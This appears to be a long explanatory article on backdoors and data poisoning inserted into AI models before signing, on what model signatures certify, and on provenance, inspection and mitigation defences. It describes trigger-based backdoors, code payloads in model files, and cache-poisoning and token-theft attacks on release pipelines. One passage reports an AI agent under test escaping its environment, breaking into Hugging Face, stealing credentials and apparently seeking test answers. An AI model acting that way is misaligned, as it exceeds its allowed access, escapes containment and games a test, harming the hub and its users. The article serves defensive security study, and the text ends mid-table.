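# Backdoors and poisoning inserted before a model is signed

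## What a model signature certifies and what happens before it is made

Model signing means attaching a digital signature to an AI model's files so that anyone who downloads them can check who released the model and whether the files have changed since. The most important files hold the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. A large model has billions of weights, and reading them does not tell a person how the model will behave, so users depend a good deal on knowing where a model came from. The person or organisation that releases and signs a model is called its publisher. Some large publishers have signed the models they release since 2025.

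A signature protects files from the moment of signing onward. If an attacker has already corrupted the training data, or an employee has already edited the weights, the publisher unknowingly signs a corrupted model, and the signature still verifies for every user who checks it. Cryptography alone does not settle how such tampering gets in, whether anyone can find it afterwards, or what a user may reasonably conclude from a valid signature.

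### From training data to signed files

A company that wants to publish a coding assistant, a language model that completes programmers' code, first needs training data. According to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025), developers of large models scrape text from a wide range of public sources, and some datasets are only lists of web addresses. An attacker may be able to buy a domain on such a list and replace the site's content. This is a form of data poisoning, the placing of harmful examples in the data from which a model learns. To poison the coding assistant, the attacker might buy a tutorial site's lapsed domain and fill the site with sample code that contains a security hole.

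*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) lists the inputs to training as datasets, the model's source code, machine-learning frameworks and, optionally, a model pretrained by someone else. An attacker can tamper with any of these. An attacker who controls the training code, or an open-source library it depends on, can change what the model learns without altering the data. A pretrained model may already contain a backdoor.

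A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, which is a pattern chosen by the attacker. For example, a backdoored coding assistant might write sound code unless the open file contains a particular company's copyright notice, which is the trigger for inserting an exploitable flaw. For image models, NIST gives the example of a square of white pixels that makes the model return whatever label the attacker wants. NIST adds that a trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, or users would grow suspicious. Poisoning is one way to create a backdoor, though it may only make a model worse, and an attacker can also create a backdoor by editing the weights directly.

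After the main training run, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on smaller and more carefully chosen data. For language models, people usually write example answers and then compare the model's outputs, and the developer trains the model towards the answers they preferred. Developers may recruit many contributors for this work, and an attacker can be one of them. The team that fine-tunes a model is also often not the one that first trained it. Google (2025) describes three stages (training a large general-purpose model, fine-tuning it, and building it into an application) that different teams and sometimes different companies carry out. They pass the model along through hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle, which store models for download. Anyone who breaks into the storage between two stages can alter the weights.

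Then the company packages the model. It may compress the weights so that they run faster, and it converts them to a file format and adds a configuration file and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model processes. At this stage, an attacker can use a cruder method and add a payload, which is ordinary malicious program code carried in the model's files, not something the model has learned. For example, a few lines of code could send the user's saved passwords to the attacker as soon as the user's computer loads the model. Some file formats make this possible, including pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program loads it.

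Signing tends to come last in the release process, the automated steps that turn code, data and weights into published files. The chipmaker NVIDIA signs its models after training, optimisation and packaging, just before publication (*Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*). The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry body, would prefer models to be signed as early as possible, because a malicious or compromised insider could change a model between the end of training and publication (*Signing ML Artifacts*, 2025). *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites an insider attack in which a ByteDance intern sabotaged the company's internal models.

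Signing a model at the end of training and again at publication would expose any swap of the weights made in between. It would not protect against poisoned data or altered training code, because these affect the weights before the first signature.

### How the OpenSSF format signs a model

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the common signature format that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) formalised in June 2025. The format relies on cryptographic hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single weight gives a completely different one. A good hash function also makes it infeasible to construct two files that share a hash.

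The signing software first hashes every file in the model. It can split very large files and hash the pieces in parallel. Next it writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its hash. It then computes a signature from the whole manifest and a private key that only the publisher should hold. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

One signature over the full list of files is better than a separate signature on each file. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that separate signatures could leave a user with a mixture of individually valid files that were never meant to work together. The manifest and the signature are stored together in one small file beside the model, often called model.sig, so the model's own files are unchanged.

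A public key doesn't identify its owner, so users need some way to connect it with the publisher. The format lets a publisher hand out the bare key or use a certificate, a document that ties the key to a named organisation. The software defaults to Sigstore, an open-source signing service that replaces long-lived keys with logins. A person or automated workflow logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a short-lived certificate that ties a fresh key to that login. The software then signs the manifest, and the event is recorded in a public log that accepts new entries and never deletes old ones. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the certificate and log entry let users verify the model even after the certificate has expired.

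The user tells the software which key or identity to expect. According to the documentation of the reference software, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the program first checks that the signature on the manifest is valid. It then hashes the files on the user's disk, compares the results with the hashes in the manifest, and rejects the model if there is any mismatch.

This protection covers only the files listed in the manifest. IBM tells users of its Granite models to leave certain version-control files out of the comparison, which is harmless enough, but a publisher could exclude other files in the same way.

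Hashing also takes time. Gan and Ghodsi report up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, which has about 1.6 billion parameters (weights) and is tiny by current standards. Their system moves the work onto the graphics processor and runs up to 269 times faster than their baseline, so that users can check a model every time they load it. Frequent checks help against someone who alters a stored copy. But Gan and Ghodsi assume that the model's provider is secure when it signs, and faster checks add no protection against tampering before then.

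### Why a tampered model passes

The procedure is simple enough to write down exactly. Let a model M consist of files f₁, …, fₙ stored at paths p₁, …, pₙ, and let H be the hash function. The manifest is

L(M) = { (p₁, H(f₁)), …, (pₙ, H(fₙ)) }

and the publisher, who holds the private key sk, computes the signature σ = Sign(sk, L(M)). A user with the public key pk receives some files M′, a manifest L and a signature σ. The user's software accepts the model when both of these hold:

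1. Check(pk, L, σ) = valid
2. L(M′) = L

Suppose the publisher's folder contains M*, a version of the model with a backdoor, at the time of signing. The publisher's software computes L(M*) and signs it with sk. Condition 1 holds because the public key pk validates every signature that the matching private key produces. Condition 2 holds because the user hashes the same files that the publisher hashed.

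Neither condition depends on the training data, the training code or who had access to the weights. The outcome depends only on the file hashes, the signature and the public key, so M* passes just as M would have. Sigstore adds an identity, a certificate and a log entry, but these concern who signed and when, so M* still passes.

An example shows how much the timing matters. Suppose the coding assistant has a configuration file with the hash 91c4, a tokenizer with the hash 5be0 and a weights file with the hash a7f2 (invented values, cut to four characters). An attacker has prepared a backdoored weights file with the hash 0d3e and wants users to run it.

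| What the attacker does | Signature on the manifest | Hashes on the user's disk | User's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the weights file after signing | Valid | Mismatch: 0d3e against a7f2 | Rejects |
| Swaps the file after signing and writes 0d3e into the manifest | Invalid | Match | Rejects |
| Swaps the weights file before signing | Valid | Match: 0d3e against 0d3e | Accepts |

The attacker in the second case could also sign the rewritten manifest with their own key, but verification would still fail for a user who requires the publisher's key or identity. To succeed after signing, the attacker has to steal the publisher's signing credentials, forge a signature or find a second file with the hash a7f2, whereas before signing they only need access to the folder.

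Red Hat demonstrated a version of the first case on a real model, IBM's Granite 3.2 with two billion parameters. It signed the model, verified it successfully, then deleted the configuration file and tried again. Verification failed with the message "Signature mismatch", which is slightly misleading because the signature was intact and the hash comparison had detected the missing file. If Red Hat had deleted the file before signing, the same command would have reported success on an incomplete model.

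Ordinary software has the same weakness. Programmers' tools often record the hash of a package when they first install it and refuse any later copy that differs. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, notes that this hash shows the bytes have not changed but cannot show "whether they were ever the right bytes". Nesbitt argues for signing, which also ties the bytes to a source, but that tie is only as reliable as the control over who can publish a release. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that many package registries, the public sites from which programmers download code, sign whatever their account holders upload, so a release pushed with a stolen access token gets the same registry signature as a genuine one.

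### What Sigstore itself guarantees

According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a valid signature guarantees, under normal operation, that the signer authenticated to Sigstore with the stated identity at the stated time. It does not guarantee that the signer was entitled to use that identity, that the signer should have signed this particular artifact, or that the artifact is "good". Users need their own policy about which identities to trust for which software.

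CoSAI overstates what a signature guarantees when it writes that a user who verifies one can be assured the model is the one the producer intended to release. A publisher whose systems an intruder controls may sign a model that nobody at the company intended to release. The same CoSAI paper is more accurate when it limits the guarantee to the interval between signing and verification, and when it says that signing does not inherently guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Google says that signing during training and checking at every later step lets users trust the model, "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised", which is the assumption in question when a backdoor is planted before signing.

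The public log offers some help against misuse of a publisher's identity. A company that watches the log can spot a signature it did not expect, and Sigstore's developers present this as a defence against a rogue insider who releases models in the company's name. This works only if somebody is watching, and Sigstore's *Security model* leaves it to users to look for unauthorised certificates. And when a tampered model goes out in a scheduled release, its log entry looks like any other because the signing event was genuine.

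The identity guarantee can also fail. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore that turned one stolen login token into permanent signing access, which short-lived certificates are meant to prevent. A bug like this can be fixed, but no fix to Sigstore would stop M* from being accepted, because that acceptance does not result from a bug.

### Who signs models now

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, using the OpenSSF format, and describes itself as the first major model hub to do so. IBM followed with its Granite 4.0 language models. Soule and Bergmann announced in *IBM Granite 4.0* that IBM signs each checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) before release and ships it with a model.sig file. IBM still calls the feature experimental in its instructions for users.

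These signatures cover less than a "signed" badge may suggest. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* shows how to check the signature on Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta trained and NVIDIA distributes. A successful check establishes that NVIDIA published these files and that nobody has altered them since, but it does not show what happened to the weights at Meta.

Hubs could also sign models themselves. In April 2025 Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues wrote that the open hubs gave no indication of whether an uploaded model matched what its makers had intended during training. OpenSSF outlines a scheme in which the hub would sign each model during upload and display a "signed" status to confirm its authenticity. That would spare small publishers the work of signing. But protection would start only at upload, so an attacker would have more time to tamper with the model before it is signed than if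 it were signed at the end of training.

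## Three views of how a signed model can earn trust

Signing a model earlier leaves an attacker less time to tamper with it. Google's open-source security team, OpenSSF and CoSAI hold the provenance view, which extends this idea. They want publishers to sign every dataset, checkpoint and model, and to keep a signed record of how they made each one. Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, holds the inspection view, as do the security company CrowdStrike and firms that make scanners for model files. They prefer to examine the finished model, whoever signed it. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and co-authors, and Choudhary and co-authors, hold the mitigation view. They argue that some backdoors will escape any practical examination, so users need ways to disable backdoors that nobody has found.

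### Recording every step

The case for provenance starts with how hard it is to examine a model. Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's AI working group, said in the foundation's podcast interview *Signing the Future* (2026) that nobody can tell from the weights whether a model is malicious and that users find out only when they run it. Even running it may reveal little. Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper, that people can observe a model on only a small fraction of its possible inputs. An attacker who picks a rare trigger can expect it to fall outside that fraction.

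Supporters therefore ask how the publisher made the model. The white paper lists questions that an organisation should be able to answer about any model it uses, including who created it, which system trained it, what data went into it and whether anyone has changed it since publication. To let people check the answers, Google proposed in 2023 to combine signatures with SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification for recording how developers build software. A build system that follows SLSA produces a signed statement, called an attestation, that lists the inputs and the process that turned them into the output. Google treats a training run as a build and the training data as one of its inputs.

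For the coding assistant, this would mean signing the scraped dataset as soon as it is complete. The training program would check that signature before reading any data, and the fine-tuning team would check the base model's signature before starting work. Checkpoints need signatures too, because a long training run restarts from the latest one after a crash. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' work by corrupting the checkpoint from which training restarted. A program that signed each checkpoint and checked the signature before restarting would have refused the corrupted one, unless the saboteurs could also use the program's signing identity. Google's signing library could already sign checkpoints in 2024, but the feature was off by default because signing such large files causes delays.

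Records also help, modestly, even if no one catches an attack in time. OpenSSF's GUAC tool collects signed records into a searchable graph. Suppose a researcher discovers, a year after the release, that an attacker had taken over the tutorial site in the training data. In Maruseac's ideal future, the company would mark the dataset as bad and GUAC would list every model trained on it, so staff would not have to piece the list together from spreadsheets.

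Google runs a strict version of this system for its ordinary software. Several people must approve each change to the code, and only build systems hardened against tampering may produce the programs that run in its data centres. Chaudhuri and colleagues write that these controls and SLSA address nearly every risk in their paper, and that catalogues of datasets address the rest. The details in their paper support a weaker claim for AI models. In 2024 Google was still adopting SLSA for its models, and its records of where data came from did not yet show whether anyone had tampered with the data. They also acknowledge that developers often train models in improvised steps that are not recorded in a central configuration, and that datasets may be too large for people to review after every change.

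The public tools still need work. CoSAI describes three levels of maturity. At the lowest, a signature ties a model's files to its creator. At the next, signatures link the model to the datasets and earlier models it came from. At the highest, detailed attestations let a user's software automatically accept or reject the model. The OpenSSF format that NVIDIA and IBM use can hold only one claim per signature file, so a model with a long history could end up with tens of attestation files beside its weights. Maruseac's group is working on a single file to hold them all. The group's initial proposal put each signature on its own line, which would have let someone remove an unwelcome claim by deleting its line.

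### Google's diagram of supply-chain risks

In April 2025 Google published a diagram of how developers build a single model, marking the risks and where signing can defend against them. According to Google, developers could prevent most of the compromises in the diagram by signing the model during training and verifying it before every use. OpenSSF's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* (2025) shows the same process with eight labelled risks.

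Google's text does not go through the check marks one by one, but its 2023 post explains in words what signing covers. It credits signing with exposing hubs that swap models, dealing with break-ins at a hub and helping users avoid a bad model. It lists compromised source control, a compromised training process and injected vulnerabilities as attacks that signing does not cover and that SLSA records could address. Applied to the eight labels, that division gives roughly this result:

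| Risk | What happens | Does a signature on the finished model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone corrupts data before or while the developer collects it | No |
| Use bad training data | The developer trains on malicious or mislabelled examples | No |
| Source tampering | Someone alters the model's source code | No |
| Inject vulnerability | The training framework contains a flaw or backdoor | No |
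| Model poisoning | A pretrained model has a backdoor, or someone alters it before fine-tuning | Only against changes made after its first developer signed it |
| Compromise model storage | Someone alters the model on a hub | Yes |
| Use bad model | An application developer deploys the wrong model, or one that nobody has tested properly | Only against the wrong model |
| Exploit model (mis)prediction | An attacker takes advantage of a deployed model's wrong outputs | No |

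Signing does help against an attack like PoisonGPT, in which researchers edited a popular open model to spread misinformation, then uploaded it under a legitimate-looking name. Google notes that if models were signed, such a copy would either fail verification or be traceable to whoever uploaded it.

*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025), which Maruseac also co-wrote, gives a lower estimate than Google's "most". It uses a standard diagram of eight points of attack on ordinary software to analyze models. It concludes that signing, together with a public log that publishers monitor, defends against two of the eight, the upload of a modified model and the compromise of a hub. Google reaches its higher estimate by assuming that the training infrastructure is sound. Even if it is, signing a dataset that an attacker has already poisoned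 preserves the poison. Chaudhuri and colleagues claim only that signing datasets would narrow the opportunity for poisoning, which is more defensible.

### The claimant model

A signed record can be false, so CoSAI recommends using the claimant model, a framework for deciding who relies on a signed statement and who checks it. Trillian's *Claimant Model*, part of the documentation for Google's public-log software, defines the roles. A claimant signs a statement that makes a claim. A believer relies on the claim to do something they would not do if it were false. A verifier checks claims and reports false ones to an arbiter, who can act against the claimant. Every claim must be falsifiable, meaning someone could in principle show it to be false.

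CoSAI applies this to models with three forms of claim, each tied to an identity A:

1. Integrity: A attests that model X has a given hash.
2. Provenance: A attests that process P produced model X from inputs I.
3. Property: A attests that model X has some property, such as a score on a particular test.

Users first decide which identities they trust, then check the signatures. If a publisher turns out to have signed a false claim, users can trust that publisher less. CoSAI expects this to reward publishers who invest in security, because customers will prefer their models. It also argues that attackers who want to hide their involvement would have to compromise several parties, such as the system that builds the model and the one that issues signing credentials. That argument does not hold for tampering before signing, because the publisher will sign the altered files anyway.

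The approach borrows from Certificate Transparency, which engineers created after the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a company that issued certificates used to verify websites' identities. Public logs now record these certificates, so site owners can look for any they never requested. Meiklejohn and colleagues consider it difficult, if not impossible, to prevent attacks on model integrity by technical means, and they aim to detect attacks afterward in a similar way.

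The comparison works for a forged release, because a publisher knows which models it meant to sign. It works less well for a backdoor, because the publisher doesn't know that someone has poisoned its data. The publisher's claims may all be true, because the files have the stated hash and the stated process produced them from the stated dataset. The claim that matters to the user is that the model has no backdoor. Anyone who found the trigger could refute that claim, but until someone does, the arbiter has nothing to act on.

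The threat of lost trust also doesn't work equally well against every cause of false claims. Trillian's *Claimant Model In-Depth* lists bugs, human error, greed, insiders, coercion and break-ins as causes. The threat may make a dishonest publisher weigh the damage to its reputation before lying, but an honest publisher can only respond by trying harder not to be deceived.

Google's *A guide to applying the Claimant Model* also includes a role for inspection. Its example is a phone maker that records every software update in a public log. The phone maker's own security team checks the hashes and version numbers, but the company also claims that each update is free of known attack vectors. An outside security company verifies that claim by analysing the update for malware.

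### Judging the finished model

Whatever route an attacker takes before signing, the result ends up in the files that users download. Someone can inspect those files without knowing whether the fault lay with the data, an insider or the release process. They don't need the publisher's cooperation either, which matters because few publishers sign their models. Fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face use its signing feature, according to research that Meiklejohn and colleagues cite.

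In February 2026 Microsoft made its case by distinguishing a model's code from its weights. Malicious code in a model's files is a familiar problem, and scanners can look for it before anyone loads the model, as Microsoft does for prominent models in its Foundry service. Protect AI, which also makes a scanner, keeps a public database with dozens of unsafe or suspicious models. Specialised scanners are useful because ordinary antivirus programs often miss malicious models.

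A scanner that looks for malicious code cannot find a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor contains no such code. Microsoft wants a detector that works without knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour, because a real user would know neither. Such a detector is possible only if backdoored models differ systematically from clean ones and those differences can be used to find the trigger without too many false alarms. Microsoft reports promising results with its own detector, and CrowdStrike has also built one.

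This answers part of the provenance camp's objection. Google argued in 2023 that inspection is insufficient, and compared it to taking a program apart to look for malware. Chaudhuri and colleagues went further in April 2024, saying that engineers can feasibly understand an ordinary program this way but that models are opaque. But a detector only has to recognise some trace that backdoors leave behind, not explain everything a model does, and experiments can test whether backdoors leave such a trace.

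Microsoft recommends its scanner as one part of a broader defence that includes a secure build process, testing before release and monitoring in use. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers who can only query a company's model have to depend on the company to run the scan.

### Disabling backdoors that nobody has found

Goldwasser and co-authors proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. An efficient test is roughly one that a computer can finish in a practical amount of time. A user who acts only when a detector flags a model will therefore never act against such a backdoor.

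A clean test result is no comfort either. Let B be the event that a model has an undetectable backdoor. By Bayes' rule, the probability of B after the model passes a test is

P(B | pass) = P(pass | B) × P(B) / P(pass)

A backdoored model passes the test at practically the same rate as its clean counterpart because the test cannot distinguish them. If B means that the model is backdoored, P(pass | B) and P(pass) therefore cancel in Bayes' rule, leaving P(B | pass) ≈ P(B). A user who put the risk at one in a thousand before the test should put it at about the same level afterwards. Signed records help only if they show that the attacker had no chance to interfere, which they cannot do when the attacker controlled the training.

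Supporters of mitigation think users should treat a model as though it might contain a backdoor, even if they haven't found one. A user could train the model further to try to overwrite hidden behaviour, or alter each input slightly so that a trigger no longer works. Both methods must leave the model's ordinary behaviour largely intact. Choudhary and co-authors also argue that defence cannot wait until a backdoor is detected.

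This approach requires neither trust in the publisher nor a detector that keeps up with attackers. But it is hard to confirm that the treatment has worked. If no test can find a backdoor before treatment, a clean result afterwards doesn't show that the backdoor is gone. Confidence has to come from a mathematical proof, or from experiments in which researchers plant a backdoor themselves and know the trigger.

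Mitigation through further training changes the weights, so the treated model no longer matches the publisher's manifest. Under CoSAI's scheme, a user who derives a new model becomes a producer, and should sign the result and record where it came from. Mitigation that only alters the inputs leaves the files unchanged, so the original signature remains valid.

### Combining the three

An organisation can use all of these methods at once. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a gate that every outside model must pass before an organisation trains, fine-tunes or deploys it. Software at the gate verifies any signatures and attestations, rejects unsafe file formats and scans for malicious code. It can also accept reports from security tools that watch the model load in an isolated environment. It then allows the model, blocks it or quarantines it for a person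 to review, and records the reasons.

In their example, a team downloads a model with no signing identity, in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines it and requires a safer format or better evidence of origin. If the model tries to contact an outside server during a trial load, the gate can block it. Models that pass still run with few permissions and limited network access, to contain the damage if the checks missed something.

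Tan and colleagues have planned an evaluation of the gate but have not reported one, and they acknowledge that static scanning cannot fully detect subtle backdoors. If an honest company trained the coding assistant on poisoned data and published it with a valid signature, accurate records and no malicious code, the gate would probably let it through. Network limits would not help much, because the harm lies in the flawed code the assistant writes, which programmers then put into their own products. To stop this attack, the gate would need a working backdoor detector or a treatment that disables the backdoor.

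### Where the views part

Supporters of all three views could accept such a gate and still disagree about how much each part is worth. Their disagreement comes down to six questions.

1. Can an attacker get an honest publisher to sign a tampered release? A signature from a careful publisher is strong evidence if this takes a rare and expensive operation, and much weaker evidence if one stolen login is enough.
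2. How little poisoned data does an attacker need? Recording and cleaning data is a realistic defence against someone who must control a large share of a dataset. A few planted pages among billions would be far harder to catch.
3. Can anyone rule out malicious code in a model's files? File formats that store only numbers might remove the problem, but users who accept other formats depend on scanners to recognise each new trick.
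4. Can testing find a planted backdoor? Microsoft evaluated its detector on backdoors that its own researchers had inserted. An attacker who has studied the detector may build a backdoor to evade it.
5. How far do the impossibility proofs reach? They rest on particular assumptions about how the attacker builds the backdoor and how much of the model the tester can see. Inspection has a permanent gap if those assumptions fit the language models that people use, and may be good enough in practice if they do not.
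6. Can a user remove a backdoor without finding it, and still have a useful model? Unless the answer is yes, the mitigation view identifies a danger but offers no remedy for it, and users are left to control how models are made and limit what they can do.

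## Whether a publisher can be made to sign a tampered release

Attackers have already made publishers of ordinary software sign tampered releases, at least twice since late 2024. They got their own code running inside an honest project's release process, and the project's systems then signed the malicious files as they would any other release. The attackers didn't forge signatures or break any cryptography.

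### Two hijacked release processes

Ultralytics makes a Python package for computer vision that had 61 million downloads by December 2024. The project used GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, to build each release and upload it to PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) describes how an attacker opened two draft pull requests, or proposed code changes, on 4 December. The attacker had hidden a command in the name of the branch that held the proposed change, and GitHub Actions ran it.

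The attacker then tampered with the build cache, where a workflow keeps files so it doesn't have to fetch them again each time. Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 went out with code that installed a cryptocurrency miner on users' machines. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis*, both versions came through the project's usual workflow, as the attestations and Sigstore log entries showed.

After the developers published clean versions, the attacker released 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, this time uploading them directly with an old PyPI access token that the project had never revoked. These versions had no attestations and matched no activity in the source repository. An installer that required attestations would therefore have rejected them but accepted 8.3.41 and 8.3.42.

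Version 8.3.45 also sent the attacker each machine's environment variables, which often include passwords and access tokens that can be used to hijack other packages. The address that collected data from Linux machines reached its 100-request limit in 43 seconds. Schulz and colleagues found that 44 of those requests came from GitHub Actions and four from SageMaker, Amazon's service for training and running models.

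The attack on TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries, was larger. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files across 42 TanStack packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry. A worm known as Mini Shai-Hulud then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the French AI company Mistral. The SLSA project's account breaks the attack into three steps:

1. The attacker opened a pull request from an outside copy of the code. A workflow for measuring file sizes ran the proposed code with the main project's own permissions, because its authors had chosen an unsafe setting.
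2. That code put poisoned files in the build cache, under the label that the release workflow would later look up. GitHub Actions shares its cache between the two workflows, so the release workflow loaded the poisoned files.
3. The poisoned files searched the memory of the machine running the release. They found the short-lived login token that identifies the workflow to Sigstore and npm, and used it to publish the malicious packages.

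The attestations on those packages correctly listed the machine type, the repository and the release workflow. A user who required that exact workflow would have accepted the packages. The only oddity was in GitHub's logs, which showed that both runs that published malicious packages had failed. The workflow's test step had caught a problem, but the attacker's code had already used the token.

All of these were software packages. No one has reported that the attackers changed any model's weights, at Mistral or elsewhere. But the same method could work on models, because the OpenSSF software by default signs them through the same kind of Sigstore login. Code that can read the token from memory can sign a weights file as easily as a JavaScript library. An attacker would have more trouble getting altered weights into place, since a large model fills hundreds of gigabytes and may never pass through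 GitHub. However, an attacker who can write to the folder may need to change only a tiny share of the weights to insert a backdoor, or could leave the weights alone and add a payload to one of the small files beside them.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an intruder broke into the systems of the model hub Hugging Face. Unlike the tampering discussed in this section, this attack came after publishers had finished and uploaded their models.

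The intruder was an AI agent that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. Between 9 and 13 July it escaped its test environment, took over a server elsewhere and used a malicious dataset to run code inside Hugging Face. It then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters. Hugging Face believes the agent was trying to steal the answers to its test.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that run on the hub). It described the company's own software packages and container images more firmly, as "verified clean". Hugging Face published a fuller timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), eleven days later. In the summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company said that the only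 customer content the agent accessed was five datasets, which appeared to relate to the test, and that no other customer-facing models or packages were affected.

The absence of any unauthorised package is good evidence that nobody swapped a model, but weaker evidence that nobody could have. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no such package doesn't show that the intruder was unable to write one. The agent had spent days inside with stolen credentials and had reached the systems that hold the company's source code.

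If the intruder had altered a model, only users of the few signed models on the hub could have detected the change by checking a signature. Everyone else would have depended on Hugging Face's investigation. OpenSSF's proposal that hubs sign models at upload would help only if an intruder like this one could not reach the hub's signing key.

### The reply from supporters of provenance

Provenance records helped investigators at Ultralytics even though the attack succeeded. The attestations showed that releases 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 had come through the workflow and not from a stolen password, so the malicious code had to be in the source repository or enter during the build. PyPI says that this narrowed the search considerably. The missing attestations on 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 led investigators to the forgotten token.

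They can also say that TanStack used too weak a build system. SLSA grades builds by level. Level 1 asks for a record of how the software was built, and Level 2 asks for a signed record from a hosted build service. At Level 3 the service must also isolate builds, so that:

- one build cannot plant false entries in a cache that another build uses
- a build cannot read the service's secrets, such as its signing key
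- one build cannot affect the environment of a later one

Several news reports said that the TanStack packages carried valid Level 3 attestations. The SLSA project disputes this, saying that npm's built-in attestations reach only Level 2 and that the attack broke all three isolation rules. A true Level 3 service would have stopped the poisoned cache from reaching the release workflow.

That seems right about this attack, but the claim is narrower than it may sound. The unsafe setting that let a stranger's code run is outside SLSA's stated scope. Level 3 also assumes that the source code is what the project wanted, so an attacker who gets malicious code approved and merged will still get an isolated build of it. On GitHub, developers reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow that someone else maintains, so whoever controls that workflow becomes a new target.

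Independent rebuilders offer another check by building the same source code on separate machines and publishing the result. They don't use the original project's cache, so a poisoned cache cannot affect their copy. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives exactly the same file, anyone can compare the two copies and see that the original is different. This comparison would have exposed the TanStack packages without anyone knowing what to look for.

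SLSA also recommends an alarm for any package that appears during a failed run, which could have shortened the exposure by hours. The alarm requires almost no resources, and a model publisher could do the same by raising an alert whenever someone signs a model outside a planned release or before the tests have passed.

### Applying the remedies to training runs

Keeping records is the easiest of these remedies to apply to model training. A training program can sign a statement about each dataset and checkpoint for very little compared with the cost of the run. But Ultralytics knew to investigate because users noticed the attack. The miner was running on Google's machines, and Google's Colab service banned those users for suspected abuse. A backdoor that activates only on a rare trigger would give nobody a similar reason to check the records.

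The isolation rules for software builds apply only partly to model training. A publisher can keep its signing key on a separate machine that accepts a finished model and never runs code from the training cluster. It can also tie every cached file to the hashes of all the inputs that produced it, as SLSA recommends for software, so that a poisoned file does not match. The rule that one build must not affect a later one is much harder to follow. Large models are trained in a series of jobs that continue from one another's checkpoints, often for weeks, while engineers restart crashed machines and adjust settings. Fine-tuning starts from the output of an earlier run, which may come from another company. A developer can declare and sign each of these checkpoints and outputs as an input to the next step, but one who works in improvised steps, as Google's researchers say is common, will have declared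 few of them.

Of the software defenses, rebuilding a release to check for tampering works least well for models. Anyone with a spare computer can rebuild a JavaScript library, but to rebuild a large language model, an outsider would need the publisher's full training data, which is usually secret, and as much computing power as the publisher used.

Even then the two copies would probably not match. Computers store most numbers in training with limited precision, so the order of addition affects the last digits. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and the order can vary from run to run. The differences grow as training continues, so two honest runs end with different weights and entirely different hashes. Developers can force a fixed order if they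 have identical hardware and software and accept slower training. Otherwise, the rebuilder can't tell from a mismatch whether anyone tampered with the model.

A cheaper scheme is to repeat only pieces of the run. Suppose the publisher saves 1,000 checkpoints, and an auditor picks k of the intervals between them at random, repeats the training in each and compares the results. Over one short interval, honest differences should stay small. If an attacker altered the weights during a single interval, the auditor's chance of picking that one is

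P(caught) = k / 1,000

so repeating 50 intervals costs about 5% of the original run and gives at most a 5% chance of catching the attacker. That may deter an employee who fears for their job. A foreign intelligence service would probably take the risk.

Neither kind of rebuilding helps against poisoned data, since the rebuilder would train on the same poison and reproduce the backdoor. Banerjee, who studies AI security at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that a developer with a trustworthy record of the data could run the whole training set back through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour. If the data contains a trigger, the model's response to it may expose both the trigger and the backdoor. Banerjee warns that this would be expensive, that a tamper-proof dataset is hard to achieve, and that the developer might have to know what misbehaviour to look for.

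Rebuilding is more practical for the steps after training. Converting the weights to another format, compressing them and adding a tokenizer take little time compared with training, and developers can usually make these steps exactly repeatable. A second team that starts from the last checkpoint and runs the same steps should get identical files. If the files differ, someone should find out why before the publisher signs the release.

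### What an insider can change

An employee may already have permission to use a workflow that an outsider would have to hijack without attracting attention. In August 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for deliberately interfering with its model training. The company said in October that the sabotage had affected a research project and not its commercial models. Gan and Ghodsi cite this insider attack, which shows that a junior employee could reach training jobs at a large AI developer but is not an example of a backdoor in a signed release.

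Banerjee calls attacks that make a model worse "sabotage" and attacks that plant a specific behaviour "subversion". Sabotage tends to show up in performance tests, but subversion would survive until signing. How an insider could plant a behaviour depends on what they can access.

| Access to | What the insider can change | What could reveal the change |
|---|---|---|
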